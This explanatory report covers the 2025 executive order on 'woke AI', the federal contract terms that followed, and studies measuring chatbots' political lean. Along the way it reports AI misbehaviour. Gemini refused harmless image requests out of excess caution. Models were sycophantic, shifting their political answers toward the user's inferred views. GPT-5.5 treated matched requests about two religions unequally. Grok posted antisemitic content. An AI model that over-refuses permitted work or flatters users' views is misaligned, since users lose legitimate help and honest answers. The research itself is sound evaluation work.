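The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Executive Order 14319, 2025) uses the word "woke" only in its title. In the text, Trump wrote about "ideological biases or social agendas" and called DEI one of the most destructive. In AI, he wrote, DEI includes suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how races and sexes appear in a model's output, discriminating by race or sex, and incorporating "concepts like critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism".

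Almost anyone would object to a model that suppresses facts or discriminates. The list of concepts is more contentious, because a model has to incorporate them to be able to explain them. Although he did not write this, Trump presumably meant models that take such ideas for granted.

David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, credited the conservative activist Christopher Rufo with helping to define "woke", according to The Star's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025), an Associated Press report. Sacks told reporters that, of the ideologies the order covered, "really DEI is the main one", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*. Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, told the AP that there is "no such thing as woke AI", only AI that discriminates and AI that works for everyone.

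### The Gemini pictures

Trump gave three examples in the order without naming a company. In one, people asked a model to draw Vikings, the Founding Fathers or the Pope, and it gave these historical figures a different race or sex. This happened with Google's Gemini chatbot in February 2024. Three weeks after Google launched the chatbot's feature for generating pictures of people, Raghavan (2024) explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* why the company had switched it off.

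Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, gave two causes. Google had tuned the feature to show people of various ethnicities when someone asked for, say, football players, but had not accounted for requests where variety was plainly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

That caution may explain another of Trump's examples, a model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. Trump attributed this to "another AI model", but Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* linked to a story about Google apologising for the same kind of refusal by Gemini. So two of the three examples probably came from one product in one month, about a year and a half before the order. The third was a model's text answer that ruled out "misgendering"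 someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

Trump's allies and Google disagree about whether Google meant to produce the Gemini pictures. The investor Marc Andreessen, a Trump adviser, called them "100% intentional" and said that large teams at these companies write such policies down and build them into their systems. According to the AP, Google said it had overcorrected for image generators' tendency to favour lighter-skinned people. Both accounts are partly right. Google's staff deliberately tuned the product for diversity, so the pictures weren't an accident of the training data. But there is no sign that anyone at Google wanted Black Founding Fathers, and the company withdrew the feature in the week the pictures went viral.

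The episode is good evidence that a developer's choices about diversity can make a product inaccurate, but much weaker evidence about the politics of text chatbots. When Trump signed the order, Michigan Public (2025) reported that scholars saw no proof that any company had deliberately designed a major chatbot to give liberal answers. Chatbots could still lean left without anyone intending it, and researchers have tried to measure whether they do.

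### Truth-seeking and neutrality

In the order, the White House told agency heads to buy only language models developed under two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, *truth-seeking*, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, *ideological neutrality*, requires a model to be a neutral, nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers also must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user prompted those judgments or can readily find them.

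The rule for developers covers only political judgments that they deliberately encode in a model and that users can't see. A developer doesn't break it if a model unintentionally picked up a political lean from its training text. If a company instructs its chatbot to use whatever pronouns people choose for themselves, it has a good argument that it complies if it publishes that instruction, but not if it hides it.

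The other parts of the two principles have no such limits. The truth-seeking principle has no exception for unintended errors, which every language model makes, and the requirement to be a neutral tool applies regardless of intent. An official who wanted to penalise a vendor could rely on these broad phrases, and the vendor would cite the narrow ones in its defence.

Trump told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to write the detailed rules, and his instructions softened the principles. OMB had to account for technical limitations, give vendors latitude, make exceptions for national security systems, and let vendors meet the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, which contains a model's standing instructions. Where practicable, it also had to avoid demanding model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because they are a valuable trade secret.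 But a vendor that broke the terms and failed to fix the problem would pay to remove its model from the agency's systems.

### The budget office's contract terms

OMB director Russell Vought issued memo M-26-04 on 11 December 2025, three weeks after OMB's 20 November deadline and on the same day Trump signed the order that led to the framework. The memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), restates the two principles almost word for word but drops "such as DEI" after "ideological dogmas". It therefore names no ideology, which would help the government if a company claimed in court that the terms discriminate by viewpoint.

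The memo tells agencies to ask every vendor of a language model for a basic set of documents: its acceptable use policy, guidance for users, and a model, system or data card. The card summarizes how the developer trained the model, what risks it found and how the model scored on tests. The vendor must also give users a way to send feedback about answers that violate the principles.

An agency may ask for more if it thinks the use requires it, for instance when the public will use the model. It can request system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, and the results of bias tests. In one such test, testers use prompt pairs, which are matching questions about opposite political sides, and compare the model's answers. The agency can also ask whether the developer changed the model to comply with non-federal regulations. That wording covers American states as well as foreign countries,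 so a vendor may have to disclose changes it made to satisfy the kind of state law Trump attacked in his December order.

Vought required each agency to set up a process for its own staff to report violations. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that feedback usually reaches only the vendor, which then decides whether to act on it. Vought's requirement partly answers this objection, since an agency could collect the staff reports itself. But Vought did not require agencies to publish the reports, and a member of the public who gets a slanted answer from a federal chatbot may be able to report it only to the company that made the chatbot.

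A bad answer does not end a contract by itself. Agencies are supposed to label the relevant terms as material to eligibility and payment, which lets them terminate for default when a vendor refuses to correct a violation they have identified. Because the terms are material, a contractor that knowingly makes a false statement about them to get paid can also face liability under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government. The law firm Crowell & Moring mentions that risk, along with suspension from federal contracting, in *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025).

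The memo has large exemptions. It excludes national security systems, though Vought encouraged agencies to apply the principles there where practicable. It also excludes AI that a contractor happens to use for its own administration. Agencies don't have to apply the terms to models they obtain under a free, open-source licence, but should look into those models before using them. For image generators, agencies have to follow the guidance when requesting documents only "where practicable". Crowell & Moring found this flexibility notable because Trump had based his argument in the order on Gemini's pictures.

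Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and write ideological neutrality into their contracts. Nine days later, the White House published the framework, which asked Congress to stop officials from dictating content for ideological reasons. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

### The Energy Department's clause

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated 8 May, shows how one agency has applied these instructions. It took effect immediately and applies to purchases in which AI is a predominant function. For now, the department has excluded its management and operating contracts, under which companies and universities run most of the national laboratories, because it found the policy hard to apply to research.

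Before asking for bids, the office that wants the AI must assess its likely impact, including on privacy and civil rights. The contracting officer then inserts a standard clause, which also binds every subcontractor. Under the clause, the vendor must keep testing for "systematic ideological, demographic, or viewpoint bias", check compliance every year, and give advance notice of changes to its safety or content-moderation policies that are likely to affect the AI's answers. If the department identifies material, systematic bias, the vendor must propose and carry out a fix at its own expense, which may mean changing the model. If the vendor doesn't cure a violation in time, the department can withhold payment, stop using parts of the system, record the failure in the vendor's performance history, or seek to terminate the contract.

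The department defines neutrality more broadly than Trump did. Trump told developers not to intentionally encode ideological judgments, but made an exception for judgments that users could see. The department requires that a system "not systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. It keeps the exception for users who explicitly request a perspective but drops the one for disclosed judgments. A vendor could therefore publish all its instructions, intend no bias, and still violate the term if its model's answers systematically favored one viewpoint.

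This can bring the two principles into conflict. If the department bought a chatbot to answer the public's questions about energy, someone might ask whether burning fossil fuels warms the planet. The accurate answer is yes, but that answer disadvantages the viewpoint of people who deny it, and the clause prohibits default responses that disadvantage any viewpoint. A sensible contracting officer would put accuracy first, but nothing in the clause gives truth-seeking priority.

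In the letter, the Energy Department also requires vendors to test for demographic bias, and defines bias as systematic unfairness in a system's results. This eases a concern raised by Brookings, which wondered whether the government would now shut out developers as too "woke" if they work to stop AI from discriminating in hiring or housing. In this department at least, the order has led to a contract that requires some work against racial and gender bias, though the AP had reported that the order would push companies to abandon years of such work.

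### Enforcement so far

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a Senate subcommittee that the consequences for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". No agency is known to have ended a contract under the principles since then.

The clearest candidate for enforcement was Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025 Grok posted many antisemitic comments, and days later xAI announced a defence contract worth up to $200 million, according to The Star. A coalition of civil society groups later complained to OMB that Grok was neither objective nor neutral, citing answers that promoted Holocaust denial and claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. Hickok, whose organisation belonged to the coalition, wrote in March 2026 that the administration had taken no action and was expanding its use of Grok. She has an interest in the complaint, but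 her examples are hard to reconcile with truth-seeking. They also suggest that officials may enforce the principles less readily against models whose errors don't resemble DEI.

Another, more mundane explanation is that agencies had signed most of their big AI contracts before the memo. Vought told them to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", or at the latest before extending them. For example, xAI's 18-month government-wide deal, at 42 cents per agency, dates from September 2025. Vendors also supply most of the evidence about their own models, and Hickok points out that the memo, unlike OMB's earlier rules for buying AI, does not mention independent evaluation.

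The rules were still spreading through the government late in 2026. On 6 March the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies use, proposed an AI clause that would override a vendor's commercial terms, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026). The draft also gave the government a licence to use the AI for "any lawful Government purpose", regardless of the vendor's safety policies, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

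Companies objected to the draft and then to its revision. The Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft, OpenAI and others, argued that vague standards exposed contractors to legal and financial risk, and that a model that produces probable answers cannot be perfectly accurate. It wanted GSA to require only "commercially reasonable efforts", according to 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that August that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with serious complaints about the revised draft, including its use of the principles.

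GSA issued its clause around the start of October as a deviation, an authorised departure from the usual contracting regulations. Will (2026) reports in *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that some earlier critics were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice. The Pentagon's guidance to its acquisition leaders on the two principles became public on 23 October, more than seven months after Vought's deadline, when Harper (2026) reported it in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

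### The argument from the government as buyer

Trump defends the policy in the order itself, writing that the government should be slow to regulate how privately sold AI models work, but that as a buyer it has an obligation to avoid models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. The argument depends on three premises: a buyer may choose what it buys, a contract can specify neutrality, and the condition doesn't affect the product everyone else uses. If all three are true, a company that sells the government a neutral model loses no freedom to say what it likes to its other customers.

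A government agency may choose which AI models it buys, and it need not buy a chatbot that gets history wrong. If an agency uses a model to draft its letters or answer the public, the model's words are in effect the agency's own, and a government may choose its own words. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, nonetheless called the order "patently unconstitutional" in letters to Google's parent company, OpenAI and other developers. Markey (2025) argued that the government should not use its purchasing power to pressure companies into adopting political viewpoints.

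The case law partly supports each side. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing government work in retaliation for their speech. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), it struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV/AIDS must adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government could decide what its programme paid for, but could not use the money to control what recipients said outside it. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, made the same point about AI contractors, according to Axios. The premise therefore holds for the model an agency uses, and Markey's objection is strongest when officials use the contract to change something else.

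Trump's administrations have sometimes targeted organisations' conduct as well as their products. In his first term, Trump told agencies to review whether they were advertising on platforms accused of censorship. On 26 March 2026, six days after the framework was released, he signed an order against "racially discriminatory" diversity activity by federal contractors, which concerns how they run their organisations. Nineteen states and Washington, D.C., sued to block it, according to Law360's *States Say Trump's DEI Rule For Contractors Is Unclear, Illegal*.

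The weakest premise is that a contract can specify neutrality. The Center for Democracy and Technology called neutrality an "impossible, vague standard" that the administration could turn into a weapon. Brookings illustrated the danger with letters from Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. Bailey complained that their chatbots had placed Trump last when asked to rank the five most recent presidents on antisemitism, and accused the companies of disregarding "objective historical facts". But such a ranking is an opinion. Bailey was a state official and wasn't applying Trump's order, but a federal official could make the same mistake when enforcing a contract.

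Neil Chilson, a Republican and former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, told the AP that the order's directives were much milder than its introduction about DEI. He said the order "doesn't even prohibit an ideological agenda" and only makes developers disclose any intentional steering, which he called "pretty light touch, frankly". He also rejected comparisons with China because nothing in the order requires or forbids particular outputs. Chinese regulators approve models before release and require them to filter out banned subjects. OpenAI seemed to agree that compliance would be easy, and said it believed its work on making ChatGPT objective already met the order's requirements.

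Chilson is right about the rule for developers, and OMB's memo supports him, since most of it is about documents. His reading fits the truth-seeking principle less well, because that principle requires truthful output. It doesn't fit the Energy Department's clause, which requires the vendor to correct answers that the department finds biased. A contract can specify disclosure quite precisely, and it can specify a test with prompt pairs and a passing score. But deciding which questions have two legitimate sides requires a political judgment.

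Vagueness may also matter less in a contract than in a criminal law. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring a federal arts agency to consider "general standards of decency" when awarding grants. The Court reasoned that imprecise criteria are less troubling when the government hands out money than when it punishes people. But it warned that the case would be different if the agency used its subsidies to penalise disfavoured viewpoints. A vendor that lost a contract would therefore do better to prove that officials had applied the principles selectively than to argue that the principles were too vague.

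On paper, the condition does not apply to a company's public product, because the terms cover only the model that the agency receives. Neil Sahota, an IBM inventor, suggested to NPR that companies might build separate "anti-woke" versions for the government, Michigan Public reported. They could do that cheaply with different standing instructions or filters.

The objection is that the same underlying model usually serves every customer, and a company won't want to train and tune a second one for a client that pays 42 cents. If an agency objects to something deep in the model's training, the easiest solution may be to change it for everybody. The order encourages this by requiring models "developed in accordance with" the principles, since development comes before any government version exists. The Action Plan's wording was broader still, because it referred to whether a developer's systems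 were free of bias, which could include products the government never buys. Jim Secreto, a former Biden official, thought the order put "strong pressure" on companies to censor themselves, and called it a "softer but still coercive route" than China's.

Defenders can reply that large customers influence products all the time, and that a company that dislikes the terms can decline the sale. That reply is fair if the effect on the public is a by-product. It became harder to defend when Trump, signing the order, urged "all American companies to join us in rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology", as Axios reported. He plainly hoped to change more than the government's own software. The Energy Department's clause leaves open whether public products will change, since it lets a vendor fix bias by adjusting either the model or its configuration, and a vendor that adjusts only the configuration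 can leave its public product as it was.

### Where the March provision agrees and where it conflicts

The censorship section and the campaign against woke AI both grew out of a passage in the 2025 Action Plan, where the administration promised that government policy would not interfere with free expression and that the government would buy only objective AI. Trump's July order carried out the promise about buying. The coercion clause would put the promise not to interfere into law, and is consistent with his remark about hesitating to regulate private models.

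The texts also use similar language, but about different people. In July Trump wrote of models that sacrifice accuracy to "ideological agendas" and of software developers who encode "partisan or ideological judgments". In March the White House asked Congress to stop federal officials from using coercion based on "partisan or ideological agendas".

A dispute under the Energy Department's clause would bring the policies into conflict. If the department told a vendor that its chatbot disfavoured a viewpoint, ordered it to adjust the model, and threatened to withhold payment, the vendor would be altering content under a government threat. To use the coercion clause, the vendor would also have to show that the department had a partisan or ideological motive. Sacks's remark that DEI was "the main one" would support the vendor's case, while Vought's omission of DEI from the memo would support the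 department's. The government would also argue that the vendor had agreed to the terms and that enforcing a contract isn't coercion.

The redress clause could cause more trouble because it has no motive test. A contract that controls a model's default answers comes close to an effort to "dictate the information provided by an AI platform". An agency could respond that it was dictating only its own chatbot's answers. That defence would work for a chatbot on the agency's website, but not if the vendor had changed its public product to satisfy the agency.

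Congress could avoid most of this problem with an exception for procurement, like the one the White House proposed for states. In its section on overriding state laws, the White House asked Congress to leave alone any requirements for a state's own use of AI, "whether through procurement or services they provide". Under that proposal, a state could not regulate AI development but could still decide what kind of chatbot to buy. The censorship section contains no matching exception for federal agencies. A court could take the omission to mean either that federal contract terms count as coercion or that the drafters never thought of purchasing as coercion.

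The choice would also apply to later presidents. If the law made an exception for procurement, a Democratic administration could name a different dogma in place of DEI and refuse to buy models that favoured it. If the law made no exception, a company could use it to challenge that administration's terms, as well as Trump's.

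## Whether chatbots lean politically, and how that is measured

A contract or law that forbids political bias needs some way to detect it. Researchers have devised many methods, and their results often conflict because people use the word "bias" for at least four different faults. A chatbot may favour one party's positions, for instance by backing gun control whenever it is asked its view. It may treat matched requests unequally, writing a persuasive speech for one side and a weak one for the other. It may refuse requests from one side only. Or it may get facts wrong in a way that helps one side.

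A chatbot can have any of these faults without the others. For example, a chatbot that never states an opinion may still write better speeches for Democrats than for Republicans. A chatbot whose answers please Democrats may be reporting facts that Republicans dislike.

### One pair of prompts

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The researchers, most of them at the research group Center for AI Safety, asked the model to criticise Christianity and then made the same request about Islam. The model listed ten numbered charges against Christianity, from the cover-up of sexual abuse to hostility towards science, and blamed most of them on the religion or its institutions. When asked about Islam, it first declined to write "a blanket attack on Islam or any religion", then offered five shorter criticisms,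 aimed mostly at governments, extremist movements and patriarchal readings of scripture.

A fact-checker would probably find little to correct in either answer. A questionnaire about party policy would also miss the difference, because neither answer takes a side between the parties. A test that counts refusals might or might not count this one, since the model refused and then did a milder version of the task. Someone would have to compare the two answers to see the unequal treatment. A user who saw only the answer on Islam would have no reason to doubt that the rule covered "any religion".

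### What questionnaires find

The most common method is to give a model a political questionnaire, and the answers usually lean left. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put 1,540 survey questions to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and compared the answers with those of real Democrats and Republicans. Every model was closer to the Democrats on a modest majority of the questions (57–63%), and on 70–77% of the 500 questions that divide the parties most.

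Törnberg and Schimmel, of the University of Amsterdam, then repeated the 500 questions, adding a sentence in which the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. The share of answers closer to Democrats fell to 14–43%, so all six models now sounded more Republican than Democratic. Claiming to be a progressive Democrat moved the answers much less, partly because they had less room to move left. The models also seem to treat an anonymous questioner as liberal. When asked which answer the questioner wanted to hear, they chose the Democratic one 75% of the time.

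This habit of agreeing with the user is called sycophancy. The left lean is still real, because someone who says nothing about their politics gets the default answers. But a user who has said they are conservative may see much less of it.

The lean also depends on what the researcher asks about. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), the independent researcher Barmettler gave 66 models a Swiss election questionnaire and found that they generally agreed most with the left-wing parties. Barmettler then gave nine leading models the official voter booklets for 48 referendums. Gemini refused nearly every time. Most of the other eight agreed most with parties of the centre and centre-right. Grok voted yes only three times and rejected progressive and conservative proposals at almost the same rate, which looks more like a bias toward the status quo than ideology. One weakness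 is that Swiss voters had already decided all 48 questions. GPT-5.4 sided with the winners 98% of the time and may have memorized some of the results.

In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Chatterjee (2026) tested eight open models on 300 variations of the Political Compass, a popular political quiz. Most models scored on the libertarian left on average, but the instructions, language and answer format strongly influenced a model's position.

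Few people ask a chatbot to fill in a questionnaire, so Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *IssueBench*, combined real requests for writing help, such as with a blog post or an essay, with 212 political issues. They tested eight models from late 2024, and all eight were much closer to Democrats than to Republicans on the 20 issues where they were compared with American voters. The researchers don't regard every consistent stance as a fault. On domestic violence, for example, hardly anyone wants a balanced essay.

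*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) examines six chatbots ahead of Sweden's 2026 election. When given neutral prompts about a proposal, GPT usually wrote balanced text, while Grok and DeepSeek more often wrote text that only supported it. Sweden is generally to the left of the United States on taxes and welfare, so an answer that sounds left-wing to Americans may be mainstream in Sweden.

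### What users perceive

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study by Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University. The researchers put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers. On 18 of the questions, people perceived nearly all the models as left-leaning. They saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as strong as in Google's. Models from Elon Musk's xAI, which advertises its lack of bias, had the second-strongest perceived slant.

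Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw one in the models of seven of the eight companies. The finding about Democrats is the most persuasive part of the study, because Republican suspicion can't explain it. The researchers also found that instructing a model to be neutral made people trust its answers more.

The ratings don't measure whether an answer was right. One answer from an Alibaba model argued for abolishing the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and people rated it as left-leaning. That is a reasonable complaint about a question of values, but on a question of fact the same method would penalise a correct answer that sounded partisan. Hall accepts this and says that some matters of fact or principle "may need to outweigh perceptions of slant". The ratings also date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and companies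 have since replaced most of the models.

### The companies' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic published their own tests within five weeks of each other, a few months after Trump's order on "woke AI". OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, covering 100 topics in five phrasings from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. GPT-5 graded each answer from 0 to 1 for faults such as dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, covering only one side, or stating a political opinion as the model's own. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% better than their predecessors. Angry liberal questions led to more biased answers than angry conservative ones did.

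OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real replies show any sign of political bias. That share is low partly because it is measured against all replies, including recipes and computer code. If one reply in a thousand were about politics, almost a tenth of the political replies could be biased and the estimate would still be correct. OpenAI chose the questions, wrote the reference answers and used its own model as the grader, and it left out answers that depend on web searches.

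Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The two requests in each pair are for the same kind of help, but from opposite political sides. A model scores well if it gives both sides similar depth, engagement and evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic released the prompts and grading instructions. Its own models did not come first, which is mildly reassuring about the test's fairness.

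Claude did the main grading. GPT-5 agreed with its grades 92% of the time, but Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite but didn't do the task. The ranking isn't quite fair, because Anthropic tested Claude, Grok and Llama with their makers' standing instructions and GPT-5 and Gemini without any. The test covers single questions, mostly about American politics, and it can't establish accuracy, because a model that wrote two equally dishonest essays could score well for even-handedness.

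Phan and colleagues applied a stricter standard to a similar idea. They had GPT-5.5 compare answers to matched prompts for 38 rhetorical techniques, such as adding caveats for one side only. On this measure Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 40.5%, GPT-5.5 38% and Grok 4.3 25.2%. These models are newer than the ones Anthropic tested, but Gemini and Grok are unlikely to have become so much worse in six months, so most of the gap from Anthropic's results probably comes from the stricter standard. A low score also doesn't show which side benefited, because the grader scored only how far the two answers diverged.

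A model could score well on that measure by hedging on everything, so Phan and colleagues also rated each answer for helpfulness. On helpfulness, Gemini scored 72.8% and GPT-5.5 scored 76.3%.

### When the model knows who is asking

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) is the best independent test of recent systems. Timoneda, a political scientist at Purdue University, held 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems available in July 2026. In most conversations, a simulated user revealed a randomly assigned view, asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Two models scored the systems' positions on abortion from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

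GPT-5.5 took a position in more than 90% of its answers and shifted that position towards the user's views, averaging 8.4 with strongly liberal users and 4.8 with strongly conservative ones. Google's Gemma 4 took no position in any of its 900 answers. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and hardly ever with anyone else. Grok 4.3 usually declined, but the positions it took favoured restrictions on average, and with strongly conservative users they came close to a total ban. Many audits score a non-answer as the midpoint of the scale, which would make most of these systems look centrist.

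On climate change, GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave sceptics almost the same answer as they gave everyone else, in line with the scientific consensus. Grok's answers averaged 9.6 out of 10 for agreement with that consensus when the user had revealed nothing, but 6.8 with strong sceptics. About a quarter of its answers to sceptics sided with them outright. All six systems condemned Nazism, even when the user sympathised with it.

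Timoneda counts a summary of both sides as a refusal if the model gives no view of its own. By that definition, Claude refused 92% of the time on abortion. Anthropic's test defined refusal as declining to help, and earlier Claude models refused 3–5% of the time. OpenAI marks a model down for expressing political opinions as its own, so it would treat many of Timoneda's refusals as good behaviour.

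The two scoring models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were also among the systems tested, although the main results held when either one was used alone. For systems that rarely took a position, the averages depend on few answers. Timoneda accessed GPT, Claude and Grok through their programming interfaces. The consumer apps carry extra instructions and may behave differently.

Vasilyev (2026), an independent researcher, used consumer apps in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*. Vasilyev asked five set-ups of Claude, Gemini and Mistral's chatbot to rate 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the United States, twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026. All five gave positive average ratings to Obama's and Biden's actions and negative ones to Trump's. The overall average was +2.65 for Obama's actions and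 −2.95 for those of Trump's second term.

Missouri's attorney general, who had complained when chatbots ranked Trump last on antisemitism, would presumably call this proof of bias. The models may agree because they are biased or because the evidence supports their ratings, and nobody knows what will happen over the next 50 years. The agreement is also less impressive than it looks because Claude helped choose the 40 actions and three of the five set-ups were versions of Claude.

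### Where a slant comes from

The main suspected causes of a chatbot's political lean are the training text, the people who rate the model's answers, deliberate tuning by the developer, and the standing instructions an operator adds later.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, examined samples of the text used to train three open models. Most documents had no political slant. Among those that did, left-leaning documents were 1.66 to 6.29 times as common as right-leaning ones, depending on the dataset. Across eight policy issues, the balance of opinion in the text correlated strongly with the models' positions (0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match). This is good evidence that the training text is a cause of those positions, though a correlation over eight issues in fairly small models can't prove it.

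Human raters may add their own slant. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* describes earlier research in which models refined with human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal, highly educated and well-paid people. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compares seven open models before and after tuning and traces their geopolitical bias to the tuning. Its questions covered matters such as whose military action was justified, so the result may not apply to American party politics.

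These explanations are hard to separate. Developers often train a "reward model" to score a chatbot's answers as human raters would. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that these models carry over values from their initial training text. A slant that appears during tuning may therefore have come from that text.

Developers also deliberately adjust their models' political slant. Anthropic, for example, has trained Claude to answer in a way that nobody could identify as conservative or liberal. Phan and colleagues trained a small open model on about a thousand prompts and raised its score for balanced rhetoric from 20.9% to 61.5%, while its answers also became more helpful. They designed both the training and the test, which makes the result look stronger than it is, but it suggests that developers can change a model's slant with little training.

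### Grok's changing instructions

Standing instructions are the easiest cause of political lean to demonstrate, because a company can change them without changing the rest of the model. xAI did this repeatedly with Grok in 2025. In February, users discovered that an instruction had briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk or Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI blamed an employee for the instruction.

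Musk also publicly objected to particular answers. When Grok's answer to a question about the greatest threat to Western civilisation was misinformation and disinformation, Musk promised to "fix that by morning". The new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's concerns (New England Public Media, 2025). By early July, xAI was telling Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased, according to *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

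The New York Times tested the effect of xAI's instructions to Grok by asking it 41 political questions under the versions used on different dates. In one example from The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, Grok declined under the May instructions to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the 6 July instructions, which included a direction to be "politically incorrect", it named the left. The business version of Grok, which lacked these instructions, gave much more neutral answers. Because the reporters varied the instructions, they came closer than most researchers to isolating a cause.

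By 11 July, more than half of Grok's answers had moved to the right, mainly on government and the economy, and about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to the Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). So an owner who wants a chatbot to have a particular slant may not get it on every topic.

The instructions could also backfire. On 8 July Grok published the antisemitic posts mentioned earlier and called itself "MechaHitler". Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) linked the posts to a new instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. In an explanation reproduced by Willison (2025), Grok's account blamed other instructions, including one to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI said an update had brought back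 outdated instructions for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

Grok's political behaviour kept changing after that summer. Timoneda had saved conversations with the older Grok 3, which matched its answers on abortion to the user's politics. Grok 4.3 still accommodates conservatives but no longer accommodates liberals. With non-answers scored at the midpoint, the average moved only from 5.10 to 4.72, so an ordinary audit could have missed the change. Timoneda could not tell whether xAI intended the change.

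### Whether neutrality is possible

Some researchers think neutral AI can't exist. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that a developer can't avoid taking some position on a political topic, even by staying silent. The political centre isn't neutral either, since it moves over time and differs between countries. Hall makes the related point that a studiously neutral chatbot may reinforce the status quo.

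*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who distinguished neutral procedures, neutral aims and neutral effects, and thought neutral effects could not be achieved. A chatbot could apply the same rules to both sides of a debate and still help one of them, perhaps because that side has better evidence.

This is a strong objection to demanding that a model be neutral, but a much weaker one to tests that compare how a model treats two sides. We can see that GPT-5.5 handled the requests about Christianity and Islam differently without knowing what the neutral view of religion is. Phan and colleagues give the example of someone who says "I hate cats", who isn't necessarily biased against cats if they dislike all animals equally. Anthropic also wants Claude to pass an "Ideological Turing Test", which means describing each side's views in a way that side would recognise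 and support. Conservatives and liberals could each judge the description of their own views without agreeing on who is right.

Someone making these comparisons still has to judge which requests match and where equal treatment should stop. Phan and colleagues' pairing of Obama with Reagan, for example, is open to dispute, and a model that argued equally well for and against the reality of the Holocaust would be even-handed but wrong. But a published list of pairs gives people something specific to dispute, unlike a bare instruction to be neutral.

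### What a neutrality requirement would need

Hall complained in *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration had demanded AI free from ideological bias without explaining how to define or measure that bias. The budget office's December 2025 memo on the Unbiased AI Principles only partly addressed this. The memo only lets agencies ask vendors for measurements of political bias, although the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reported that vendors would have to make them.

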